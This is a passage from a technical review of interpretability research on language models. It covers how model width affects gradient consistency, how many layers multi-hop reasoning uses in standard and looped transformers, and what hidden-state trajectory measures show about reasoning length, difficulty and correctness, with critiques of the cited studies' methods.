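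### Experiments that control the training

Released models of different widths usually also differ in depth, data and training settings, any of which can affect geometry. Kulkarni and colleagues measured some of these effects in their 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters. Stronger weight decay and training on more text each raised the effective rank of the output matrix. Some of the smallest models had nearly the same loss but effective ranks as far apart as 10% and 80% of the maximum.

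Batch size affected effective rank much less in the larger models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that width is the reason, since losing half the directions means losing 32 in a model of width 64 and 384 in one of width 768. Their experiments vary training settings at six model sizes, so they don't isolate width, but they show that a difference between two released models could come from the training settings. Training settings are probably less of a concern for final-layer hidden states, which varied less than the output matrix.

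Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated width more directly in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*. They trained 32-layer Llama-style models at six widths from 512 to 3,072, using eight random seeds per width and the same data, number of training tokens and optimization settings throughout.

They measured gradients at the final layer. For each text, the gradient shows how a small change in the hidden state would change the loss. If $\mu$ is the average gradient and $\Sigma_g$ the covariance of the gradients across texts, their "effective alignment dimension" is

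$$d_{\text{align}} = \min\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{\mu^\top \Sigma_g\,\mu},\ \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_g^2)}\right)$$

This measure is a signal-to-noise ratio and, despite its name, doesn't count directions in the hidden states. It would be infinite if every text had the same gradient. It rose from about 3 or 4 in the narrowest models to about 9 or 10 in the widest.

A higher value means that gradients from different texts would change the hidden state in more similar ways. When each of two samples contained one 2,048-token sequence, their gradients were orthogonal or opposed (a dot product of zero or less) 28.5% of the time at width 512 and 22.7% at width 3,072. With eight sequences per sample, the rate fell from about 0.7% to below 0.1% between the same widths. Six-layer Pythia models showed the same trend between widths of 128 and 512.

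This is good evidence that width, or something that necessarily changes with it, affects how consistent the gradients are. The main alternative explanation is parameter count, since a model six times as wide has about 36 times as many weights per layer if the other layer dimensions scale in proportion. The same optimization settings may also suit some widths better than others. Zhang and colleagues did not report participation ratios or intrinsic dimensions for these models, though the trained models would be well suited to measuring them.

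### Width and reasoning

If the toy model is a good guide, width should matter most for problems that require holding many intermediate results at once. The family story needs only the relations "son" and "sister", which even a narrow model could probably keep apart. A puzzle with dozens of people might create enough interference to cause errors, and a wider model should then tolerate more relations before failing. This prediction comes from a model that only stores and recovers features, without combining them. Theoretical bounds that relate width to depth in multi-step problems address the separate limits on combining features.

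None of these studies tests the prediction. Seven of Guda's 14 short questions involve arithmetic or logic, but the participation ratio compares whole prompts and doesn't isolate intermediate results. Mabrok used Wikipedia text, and Zhang and colleagues used general text. The reasoning tasks in *When Less is More* test whether compressed examples remain useful, not how many results a model can hold while it solves a problem.

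A direct test could use models that differ in width but have the same depth and training data, like those of Zhang and colleagues. The test would vary how many relations a story requires at once and how many steps it takes to combine them, to show where models of each width begin to fail. Probes with the same number of input dimensions for every model could check whether the relations are still readable at that point. Patching a single relation would show whether interference corrupts the others. If wider models handled more simultaneous relations but no more sequential steps, the benefit of width would probably come from storage.

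## How many layers a reasoning problem uses

The width of a hidden state limits how many intermediate results it can hold at once, and a model's depth limits how many it can compute one after another in a single forward pass. Longer chains of reasoning should therefore need more layers, but researchers disagree about whether pretrained models use more layers for problems with more steps.

### Why a chain of facts takes successive layers

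Suppose a model has learned that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and that Robert's teacher is Emma. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in one pass, it has to find Robert before it can look up Robert's teacher. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer. Chaining $k$ facts this way takes $k$ rounds of lookup.

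Some problems allow shortcuts. A model may have memorized the answer to the whole question, or it may combine relations before identifying the people. In the family stories, "son" and "sister" combine into "daughter" whoever Michael and Elizabeth are. A model could therefore combine eight relations as four pairs, then two pairs, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Ten relations would take four rounds. "The teacher of the instructor" has no one-word equivalent, so a model that combined those relations first would have to represent a table with an entry for every person.

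### Layer-by-layer lookup in trained models

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, and on questions that chain two, three or four facts. In the model trained on four-hop questions, linear probes could recover every person in the chain from the hidden state of the last prompt token, but their accuracy was low at other positions.

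The researchers then replaced this hidden state with one from a question that differed by only one person in the chain. If later layers still use information about that person, the correct answer becomes less likely. Changing the first person had its strongest effect at layer 1 and little effect higher up. Changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered at successively higher layers. The experiment shows that the model uses each intermediate result and roughly when it stops using it.

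Shallower models confirmed that depth matters. The table gives test accuracy on a smaller set of facts.

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy passed 90% only when the model had at least one more layer than the question had hops. Yao and colleagues used amounts of training data that were enough for a 12-layer model, so the shallower models might have done better with more data.

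The 12-layer model needed 20,000 training questions to learn this procedure for two hops and 2 million for four. Teaching it shorter questions first reduced the four-hop number to 100,000. Ordinary text probably contains few chains of this kind, so a pretrained model may have enough layers for the procedure without having learned it.

An intermediate result can also be present in a form that later layers don't use. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer GPT-2 on two-hop questions and moved hidden states from one question to another. If a moved state represents the intermediate entity Robert, the model should answer the second question as if its first step had led to Robert. The transfer worked mainly in the middle layers, at the token for the first relation. Early in training, it almost never worked and the model couldn't yet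 answer new combinations of facts, even though the logit lens could already decode the intermediate entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases.

The two studies find the intermediate result at different tokens, probably because their prompts put the starting entity in different places. Ye and colleagues put it first, so the model can begin at the first relation. Yao and colleagues put it after all the relations, so the model can't look anything up until it reaches the end of the question.

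### A bound on the number of layers

Yao and colleagues also proved that for some sets of relations, a transformer with $L$ layers can answer every $k$-hop question only if

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per coordinate, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer.

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the question. The relations come before the person's name, so with a causal mask, the hidden states at the relations don't depend on who the person is. The last four tokens, from the name onward, can receive information about the relations only through attention. In each layer, each head gives each of these tokens one vector of $pd$ bits, for a total of at most $4LHpd$ bits. Those bits have to specify the combined relation completely, because the model must answer correctly for any person.

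The researchers then constructed two relations that can combine in many ways. One moves everyone one place around a circle, and the other sends one particular person to a dead end and leaves everyone else in place. Chains of $k$ such relations produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different combined relations if there are at least $k+2$ people. Telling these apart takes more than $k/2$ bits, and the inequality $4LHpd \ge k/2$ gives the bound.

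The argument assumes that attention weights don't depend on the person. If they did, a head could read different relations for different people, and one fixed vector per head would no longer cover every case. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way this would help a model, but whether the bound holds without the assumption is an open question.

The bound is also very loose. For the 12-layer model, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16 bits per coordinate, it would allow one layer to handle about 1.2 million hops. The bound shows that width, heads and precision can't replace depth indefinitely, but it doesn't explain why four hops took five layers, which is more likely due to the order of the lookups.

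### Evidence that depth use is fixed

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) mainly examined Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on problems from GSM8K. The layers' outputs became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network. Most layers in the first half partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while those in the second half reinforced it. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the current prediction but had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. Csordás and colleagues concluded that these layers refine the next-token prediction rather than build results for further use.

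Other evidence also points to the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports that attention heads that combine information are most common there, and that removing these heads reduced Gemma3-12B's accuracy more than removing random heads.

To test whether harder problems shift the work upward, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score:

$$D = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

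Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. With 20 examples per level, the score didn't increase for harder competition mathematics problems or for factual questions with more hops.

They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. The deeper model could still be doing some new computation, because anything the smaller model doesn't represent would be part of the prediction error.

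*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) defines effective depth as the layer at which layer outputs switch from cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it. It compares effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives the results for base models.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
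|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that effective depth is a stable share of total depth and doesn't depend on difficulty. But the share ranges from 0.43 to 0.73, and in the two deeper models the switch comes three layers later on mathematics than on HellaSwag. Those differences could reflect difficulty, subject matter or noise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One measure, based on the logit lens, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME24.

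### One family story, layer by layer

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more directly by using 100 family stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. There were 14 possible answers, each a single token.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the final "'s" of each story. In every model, family words became very likely around two-thirds of the way through the layers. For the two-hop story about Michael, John and Elizabeth, they recorded whether "daughter" was the most likely word overall and whether it was the most likely of the 14 family words.

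Patching shows where the information in "son" goes. If "brother" replaces "son", Elizabeth becomes Michael's sister. The researchers take one hidden state from the run on the original story and insert it into the run on the changed story. They calculate recovery as Sharma and colleagues did for brackets, but they use the score for "daughter" minus the score for "sister" and count negative recovery as 0. If this difference is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5.

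| Position of the inserted state | Lowest layers | Highest layers |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word | Near 1, because later tokens have not yet read "brother" | Near 0, because they have already read it |
| The final "'s" | Near 0, because this token is the same in both stories | Near 1, because the information from "son" has arrived |

If recovery is low at both positions in some layer, other tokens carry the information, perhaps the one for "John". High recovery at the final token doesn't show that the model has combined the relations, since the inserted state could still represent "son" separately. The logit lens helps by showing whether "daughter" is already readable from that state.

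### Longer stories in pretrained models

In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers later for long stories. Lower accuracy on long stories could make the rise seem to start later, but the smaller models also reached different accuracies for short and long stories and didn't show this delay.

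In the patching experiments, information left the changed word at lower layers when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues interpret this as the model using more layers to combine information across tokens. A simpler possibility is that longer stories have more tokens after the changed word, which gives the model more places to copy the information early. Information also reached the final token earlier in longer stories about siblings, but not in stories with more varied relations. Each comparison used at most 30 stories and included only those where changing the word changed the model's answer, whether or not either answer was correct.

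The last layers can lose a correct answer. On 10-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the output, where the most likely token was often a blank line of underscores. The model's later training used a chat format that the researchers didn't, so the drop may be a formatting problem. Accuracy at the output alone would therefore understate how often the model reached the correct answer. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words fell somewhat in the last layers.

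### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues suggest that averaging over many answer tokens hid adaptive depth use in the earlier work. If only five tokens in a 100-token solution each need ten extra layers, the average rises by half a layer.

This explanation fits some of the measures that Hu and colleagues used better than it fits the depth score from Csordás and colleagues, who took the largest effect over examples and token positions, then averaged over later layers. A maximum can also hide a difference, because one difficult token in an easy solution can raise it. More importantly, their score includes only effects on later tokens. In the models that Yao and colleagues trained, the whole chain of lookups happened at the last prompt token. Such computation can determine the next word without leaving anything that later tokens use.

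Another of their tests should have detected such work. They erased a token's hidden state at each layer to see how many layers passed before the answer stopped depending on it. If a model uses later relations in later layers, the tokens that express those relations should matter through more layers. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer, whatever their place in the calculation. This is better evidence against step-by-step composition, but it comes from individual prompts, and the result for a two-hop factual question was less clear.

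Coarse difficulty levels also may not match the depth a problem requires. A competition problem may be hard because it requires an unusual idea or a long solution, even if each written token needs no more computation than usual. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 differ in topic and format as well as difficulty. Even the number of hops may exaggerate the difference in required depth. If a model combines family relations in pairs, a 10-hop story takes only three more rounds than a two-hop one, a difference that would be easy to miss in a 40-layer model.

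Curth and colleagues also applied the earlier measures of layer outputs to their own stories. The later layers again contributed less, but differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent across pretrained models. The logit lens did show a difference in some of the same models, so the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement.

### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which updated every weight, or LoRA, which trained only small corrections to the attention matrices. Both groups of models learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training, and used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

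Only the fully fine-tuned models reached the right answer in later layers for longer stories. They also began combining relations while reading the story, at tokens throughout the text and in all layers. They could use all these layers for the task because they were trained only on the final answer. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14.2 to over 1,000 after full fine-tuning but only to 14.5 after LoRA. Pretrained models have to predict ordinary text at every position, which may leave fewer layers available for combining a long chain of relations.

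Adaptive depth didn't help the models with even longer problems. The LoRA models kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse, possibly because they had already used all the available depth for 10 hops. The longer stories contained more sibling relations and possible shortcuts, so the LoRA models' success doesn't prove that they can combine 15 relations.

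Csordás and colleagues found a similar effect of training in small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Later steps of a calculation used deeper layers in these models, although the researchers examined only four examples. Across both studies, the evidence for adaptive depth is stronger in models whose training focused on the task than in general-purpose models.

### Models that reuse their layers

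In an ordinary stack, each layer has different weights, so a fact stored in a lower layer may not be available for a later step. Ye and colleagues found signs of this in a model that could use a fact as the first step of a new question but not as the second, unless it had seen that fact as a second step in training. A looped model applies the same weights repeatedly, so it could in principle look up a fact at any step.

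Sharing weights across layers doesn't always help. Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, which shares them. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% and the transformer 48% when the models were trained to predict only the answers. When they were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the transformer 41%.

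Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, measured how representations change over repeated steps. Their large model has one opening layer, five shared layers that it runs six times, and five closing layers. After each repeat, a gate $g_r$ mixes the old hidden state with the shared layers' output $o_r$, coordinate by coordinate:

$$h_r = g_r \odot h_{r-1} + (1-g_r)\odot o_r$$

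They used CKA to compare the steps with each other and with the layers of GPT-2 Large, an ordinary 36-layer transformer.

| Hidden state after | Prediction loss | Most similar GPT-2 Large layer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening layer | 5.29 | 2 |
| Step 1 | 3.77 | 2 |
| Step 2 | 3.14 | 11 |
| Step 6 | 2.68 | 11 |

The opening layer and step 1 had a CKA of 0.996 with each other but about 0.33 to 0.65 with later steps. Steps 2 to 6 all had a CKA of at least 0.907 with each other. Hegazy and colleagues describe this as a transition between two phases. The updates also shrank from 32% of the hidden state's size at step 1 to 11% at step 6.

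But the largest improvement in loss came at step 1, where CKA hardly changed. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so it can miss changes that matter for prediction. The sharp break before step 2 could also come from a single dominant direction, such as a first-token vector with a very large norm. Recomputing CKA without that token would test this.

No repeated step closely resembled GPT-2 Large's upper layers. The looped model may still have such a stage, because the comparison left out the five closing layers that run after the repeated steps. Training also used a random number of repeats, which rewards the model for predicting well after only a few. Running the model for 12 steps instead of 6 raised the loss slightly, to 2.74.

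Hegazy and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of tokens improved about ten times as much over the six steps as the easiest tenth. They call this implicit routing of computation. But every token gets the same six steps, and tokens that start with a low loss have little room to improve.

### Intermediate results in larger looped models

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, followed an intermediate result in Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. One of their prompts asks for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model has to identify Italy without seeing its name. Their lens estimates how a small change in one hidden state $h_v$ affects a later one, $h_t$, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

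$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix translates it into the later layer's coordinates, where the output matrix can read it.

Wang and Reid could still read "Italy" after translating states within one of Ouro's loops, but not after translating them from one loop to the next, although both loops represented it. In the ordinary 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, it remained readable across 39 layers. Ouro's training applies the output layer after every loop, which probably makes each loop's final state suited to predicting words. The next loop then rebuilds the intermediate result, so an edit lasts only if the researchers repeat it in every remaining loop. This agrees with Blayney and colleagues' earlier finding that loops tend to repeat the stages of an ordinary model. It also suggests that Ouro doesn't simply handle one hop per loop,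 though one riddle is limited evidence.

Huginn receives the original input each time it repeats its four-layer block. Wang and Reid found that content persists across its 16 repeats because the model keeps recomputing it from that input. Their readings and edits worked only over about two repeats.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 to look for successive reasoning steps in Huginn. If the model worked in order, "6" should become readable before "7". On 67 problems that Huginn solved, both numbers rose quickly in the early repeats, and the final answer generally ranked higher than the intermediate one.

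This is only weak evidence against ordered steps, because the result depends on how the hidden states are decoded. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens returned unrelated words such as "friendships", while Huginn's closing layers decoded the same state as digits. After the first layer, the logit lens returned digits and the closing layers mostly did not. The intermediate result could also be present in a form that neither method can decode. Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching as a next step.

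More repeats helped little on longer problems. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 repeats to 4.9% with 32 and stayed near that level up to 256. When it could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring, but it also ran a full forward pass for every token it wrote.

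## Hidden-state trajectories during written reasoning

As a model writes out its reasoning, its hidden states at any one layer trace a trajectory. Researchers measure the shape of these trajectories to test whether it reflects the logic of an argument, the difficulty of a problem or the correctness of an answer. Text length and answer format also affect the shape, and several published results don't separate these influences.

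### What the measures mean on a three-step argument

Take the argument "All smart people are red. Fiona is smart. So Fiona is red." Suppose a researcher averages the hidden states at one layer over each sentence and gets the vectors $y_1=(0,0)$, $y_2=(3,0)$ and $y_3=(3,4)$.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The vector $y_t$ itself | (0,0), (3,0), (3,4) |
| Step, or velocity | $y_t - y_{t-1}$ | (3,0), (0,4) |
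| Directness | Distance from start to end, divided by the length of the path | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Menger curvature | $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle through three successive points | 1/2.5 = 0.4 |
| Effective dimension | Number of principal components that hold 95% of the variance | 2 |

If translating the argument into German adds 10 to a third coordinate of every vector, all the positions change but the other four measures stay the same. A constant offset for language or topic cancels out in the steps and curvature, so a researcher might look for logic there.

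Unlike the average turning angle that Skean and colleagues use, Menger curvature depends on how far the path moves as well as how sharply it turns. Doubling all distances leaves a 90° angle between two steps unchanged but halves the Menger curvature, for example from 0.4 to 0.2.

### The same logical form in different topics and languages

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trajectories follow logical form. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps and reword each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Six models read the texts: Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen2-0.5B, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. The models only read the arguments, so the experiment does not test how they construct them.

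The researchers averaged the final layer's hidden states over each step of the argument. They then compared texts that shared a logical form, a topic or a language. They used cosine similarity to compare positions and steps, and correlation to compare curvature. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of each argument before giving them to Qwen3-0.6B.

| Measure and model | Same form | Same topic | Same language |
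|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Positions, Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Positions, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Steps, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Steps, Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Steps, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Curvature, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

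The other four models gave similar results. Positions group mainly by language, and topic matters only slightly more than logical form. Even the values of 0.26 and 0.30 are probably due mostly to language, because about a quarter of the texts that share a form or topic with a given text also share its language. Steps and curvature group by form, although a cosine similarity of 0.17 between steps is still low.

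Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalized logic. A simpler explanation is that all versions of an argument have the same kind of sentence at the same place. If step 5 is a long conditional and step 6 a short conclusion in every version, the trajectories will move similarly there, whether or not the model represents that one follows from the other. Sentence length could especially affect curvature, because averages over fewer tokens vary more and so lie further apart.

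The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. If each text had its own random order, as seems likely, shuffling also destroyed the match between corresponding sentences. Applying the same shuffle to every version of an argument would keep that match and break only the logical order. Another test would replace the conclusion with a similar sentence that doesn't follow.

The paper also suggests that the pattern is largely independent of architecture, but all six models are transformer decoders. The paper describes only the final layer, where hidden states mostly serve to predict the next token. Intermediate results might be easier to find in the middle layers.

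### Why length has to be removed

When models write their own reasoning, they usually write more on harder problems, and length alone changes the shape of a path. Suppose a trajectory takes $n$ steps of equal length $s$ in random directions. The path has length $ns$, but its end is only about $s\sqrt n$ from its start, so

$$\text{directness} \approx \frac{s\sqrt n}{ns} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

Directness is then about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. If the states scatter around a fixed centre instead of drifting away, directness falls faster, roughly as $1/n$. Hard problems would therefore produce less direct trajectories even if the model processed every token in the same way.

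Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, removed this effect before comparing models. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To put difficulty on a continuous scale, they ran 32 models on every problem and fitted

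$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability in that subject and $b_i$ the problem's difficulty.

They then compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Four of the six were Qwen and Llama models trained on solutions by DeepSeek's R1, and the others were QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning. The researchers recorded every tenth token at five evenly spaced layers. For each model and layer, they fitted average directness $D$ to the average number of tokens $N$:

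$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the trajectory is more direct than its length predicts. The table gives the median rank correlation between this residual and difficulty.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

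Without the correction, the median for reasoning models on programming was −0.73, so correcting for length reversed the sign. The corrected trajectories of reasoning models also bent more evenly on harder programming problems, with a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and the variability of curvature. This correlation was near zero for their counterparts. On satisfiability problems, the correlations were about the same for both groups, so training for long reasoning isn't necessary for the effect.

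In programming, the gap between the groups remained under four ways of correcting for length, although its size varied. It also appeared among correct and incorrect solutions separately. Linear probes on the prompt predicted difficulty no better in the reasoning models, so easier access to that information doesn't explain the gap.

Differences in ability may also explain the gap between the groups. In programming, each reasoning model had about 10 to 50 times its counterpart's odds of solving a given problem. In mathematics, where the groups differed little in directness, the four Qwen-based reasoning models had no higher estimated ability than their counterparts. A model that can't make progress on most programming problems may write similar text for easy and hard ones. Splitting the solutions by correctness only partly addresses this, because the weaker models' few correct answers come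 mostly from easy problems. Comparing the groups on programming problems that both can often solve would help separate the effect of training from that of ability.

### Llama 8B and 70B in four subjects

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on law, science, programming and mathematics, again using only the final layer. A trajectory's displacement is the change in hidden state from the last prompt token to the last written token. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between each trajectory's displacement and the average displacement for that subject.

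| Subject | Problems | Effective dimension, 8B → 70B | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | +0.22 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | +0.15 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 → 92 | +0.18 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | −0.01 |

Anderson concludes that scale makes legal reasoning "crystallize" into a compact form but leaves scientific and mathematical reasoning unchanged. Programming problems formed more distinct clusters in the larger model, and the paper interprets these clusters as separate strategies.

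However, the dimensions in the table and the clusters both come from the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, so they describe how the prompts differ. The number of prompts also caps the dimension at 163 for programming and 499 for science.

The value 501 is probably an artifact. It appears three times, for models of different widths, and a program might return it if it computed 500 components and they held less than 95% of the variance. The paper also divides each of these dimensions by the typical dimension of a single trajectory. The ratio is 9.82 in the same three cases, which implies a single-trajectory dimension of 51, as does the 8B result for science. This looks like a similar limit at 50 components. If 501 is an artifact, the apparent lack of change in mathematics is uninformative. The drop in law could still be real, since the 8B model's true value would be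 at least 501. But the paper also claims that legal representations become ten times less "tangled". That claim depends on the ratio, which the paper reports as 9.82 for the 8B model in one place and about 1.1 in another.

Alignment depends on the written text, but the answer format could explain why it increased. The legal prompts required the answer to follow a fixed marker, and generation stopped after 512 tokens. If the larger model finished in the required format more often, more of its trajectories would end at similar tokens. The legal task is also closer to sorting by topic than to arguing a case, since the model must choose which of 14 issue areas a Supreme Court opinion belongs to.

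In every subject and at both model sizes, successive steps had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4. Successive steps between independent draws from one distribution average about −0.5, for the same reason that the baseline turning angle is 120°. The trajectories are slightly smoother than that baseline, so the negative value needs no special mechanism, such as Anderson's suggestion that attention and feed-forward layers pull in opposing directions.

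### Predicting whether an answer is correct

If trajectories reveal how well a model is reasoning, their shape should predict correctness better than simple signals do. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested a score called StALT, which needs no training. It averages how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next:

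$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,\lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert$$

The weight $w_{t,l}$ is larger for layers that change the token's hidden state more, and the weights for each token sum to 1. A higher score should indicate a correct answer.

The table compares StALT's AUROC with that of two simple baselines in two reasoning models. The "length" baseline treats shorter responses as more likely to be correct, and the "entropy" baseline does the same for responses with more confident next-token probabilities.

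| Questions | Qwen3-4B: length | Entropy | StALT | gpt-oss-20b: length | Entropy | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro, science subjects | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
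| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

StALT predicts correctness slightly better than response length does on some tasks in Qwen3-4B, but on none in gpt-oss-20b. When Furuya and Tanimura grouped responses of similar length, StALT still predicted correctness, though they show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. StALT therefore contains some information beyond length, but someone who only wants to predict correctness could often just count tokens.

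StALT includes every layer but may depend on very few. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.7771 both with the standard weighting and when the formula used only the layer with the largest change at each token. In that model, the score seems to measure change at a single layer per token.

Furuya and Tanimura also interpret a higher score as a sign of more internal reasoning. In support, they found that turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised the score on mathematics problems. But on GPQA-Diamond, it lowered the score while raising accuracy. They suggest that recalling knowledge diluted the signal there. This is possible, but then the score is hard to interpret without knowing in advance what a task requires.

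*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on hidden-state trajectories. The researchers chose 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest problems in MATH-500 and had three Qwen2.5 models solve each one three times. They recorded hidden states at a layer three-quarters of the way up each model. The classifier used the trajectories' positions, steps and speeds, and they tested it on questions it had not been trained on.

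The problems were a mix of very easy and very hard ones, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing difficulty. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of a rule that predicts a correct answer for every easy problem and an incorrect answer for every hard one. This AUROC is calculated from the models' accuracy on the two groups.

| Model | First 20% of the response | Whole response | Difficulty alone |
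|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Question difficulty could account for much of the result, and for nearly all of it in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The classifier's features include the hidden state of the first written token, which already contains information about the question. Testing the classifier within each difficulty level would show what the rest of the trajectory adds.

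The trajectory classifier beat output confidence. In a matched comparison on complete responses from the 7B model, it scored 0.91, against 0.74 for the best measure based on output probabilities and 0.84 for LLM-Check, an existing hidden-state method. After 20% of the response, LLM-Check nearly matched the classifier, scoring 0.89 to its 0.90. The classifier doesn't depend on response length, since it still scored 0.80 to 0.88 when every response was cut to 64 tokens.

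Response length is a more serious problem for the paper's other result, that effective dimension distinguishes easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. In the 7B model, trajectories averaged 155 dimensions on easy problems and 285 on hard ones. Longer solutions can span more dimensions because they contain more points. Using only the first 20% of each response doesn't remove this effect, because 20% of a longer response is also longer. Masoomi and colleagues don't test a classifier that uses length alone. Gjølbye and colleagues found that length strongly affected their two dimension measures too, and that the relation to difficulty was weaker after they corrected for length.

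### When the answer becomes readable

Predicting early that an answer will be correct is different from decoding the answer, because a model may represent a question as easy long before it has worked out the result. To find out when the answer appears in the hidden states, a researcher can train probes at several points in the chain of thought to predict the final answer. The researcher should compare these probes with a text classifier that sees the prompt and everything written so far, because once the text states the answer, a successful probe may only be recovering it from the text.

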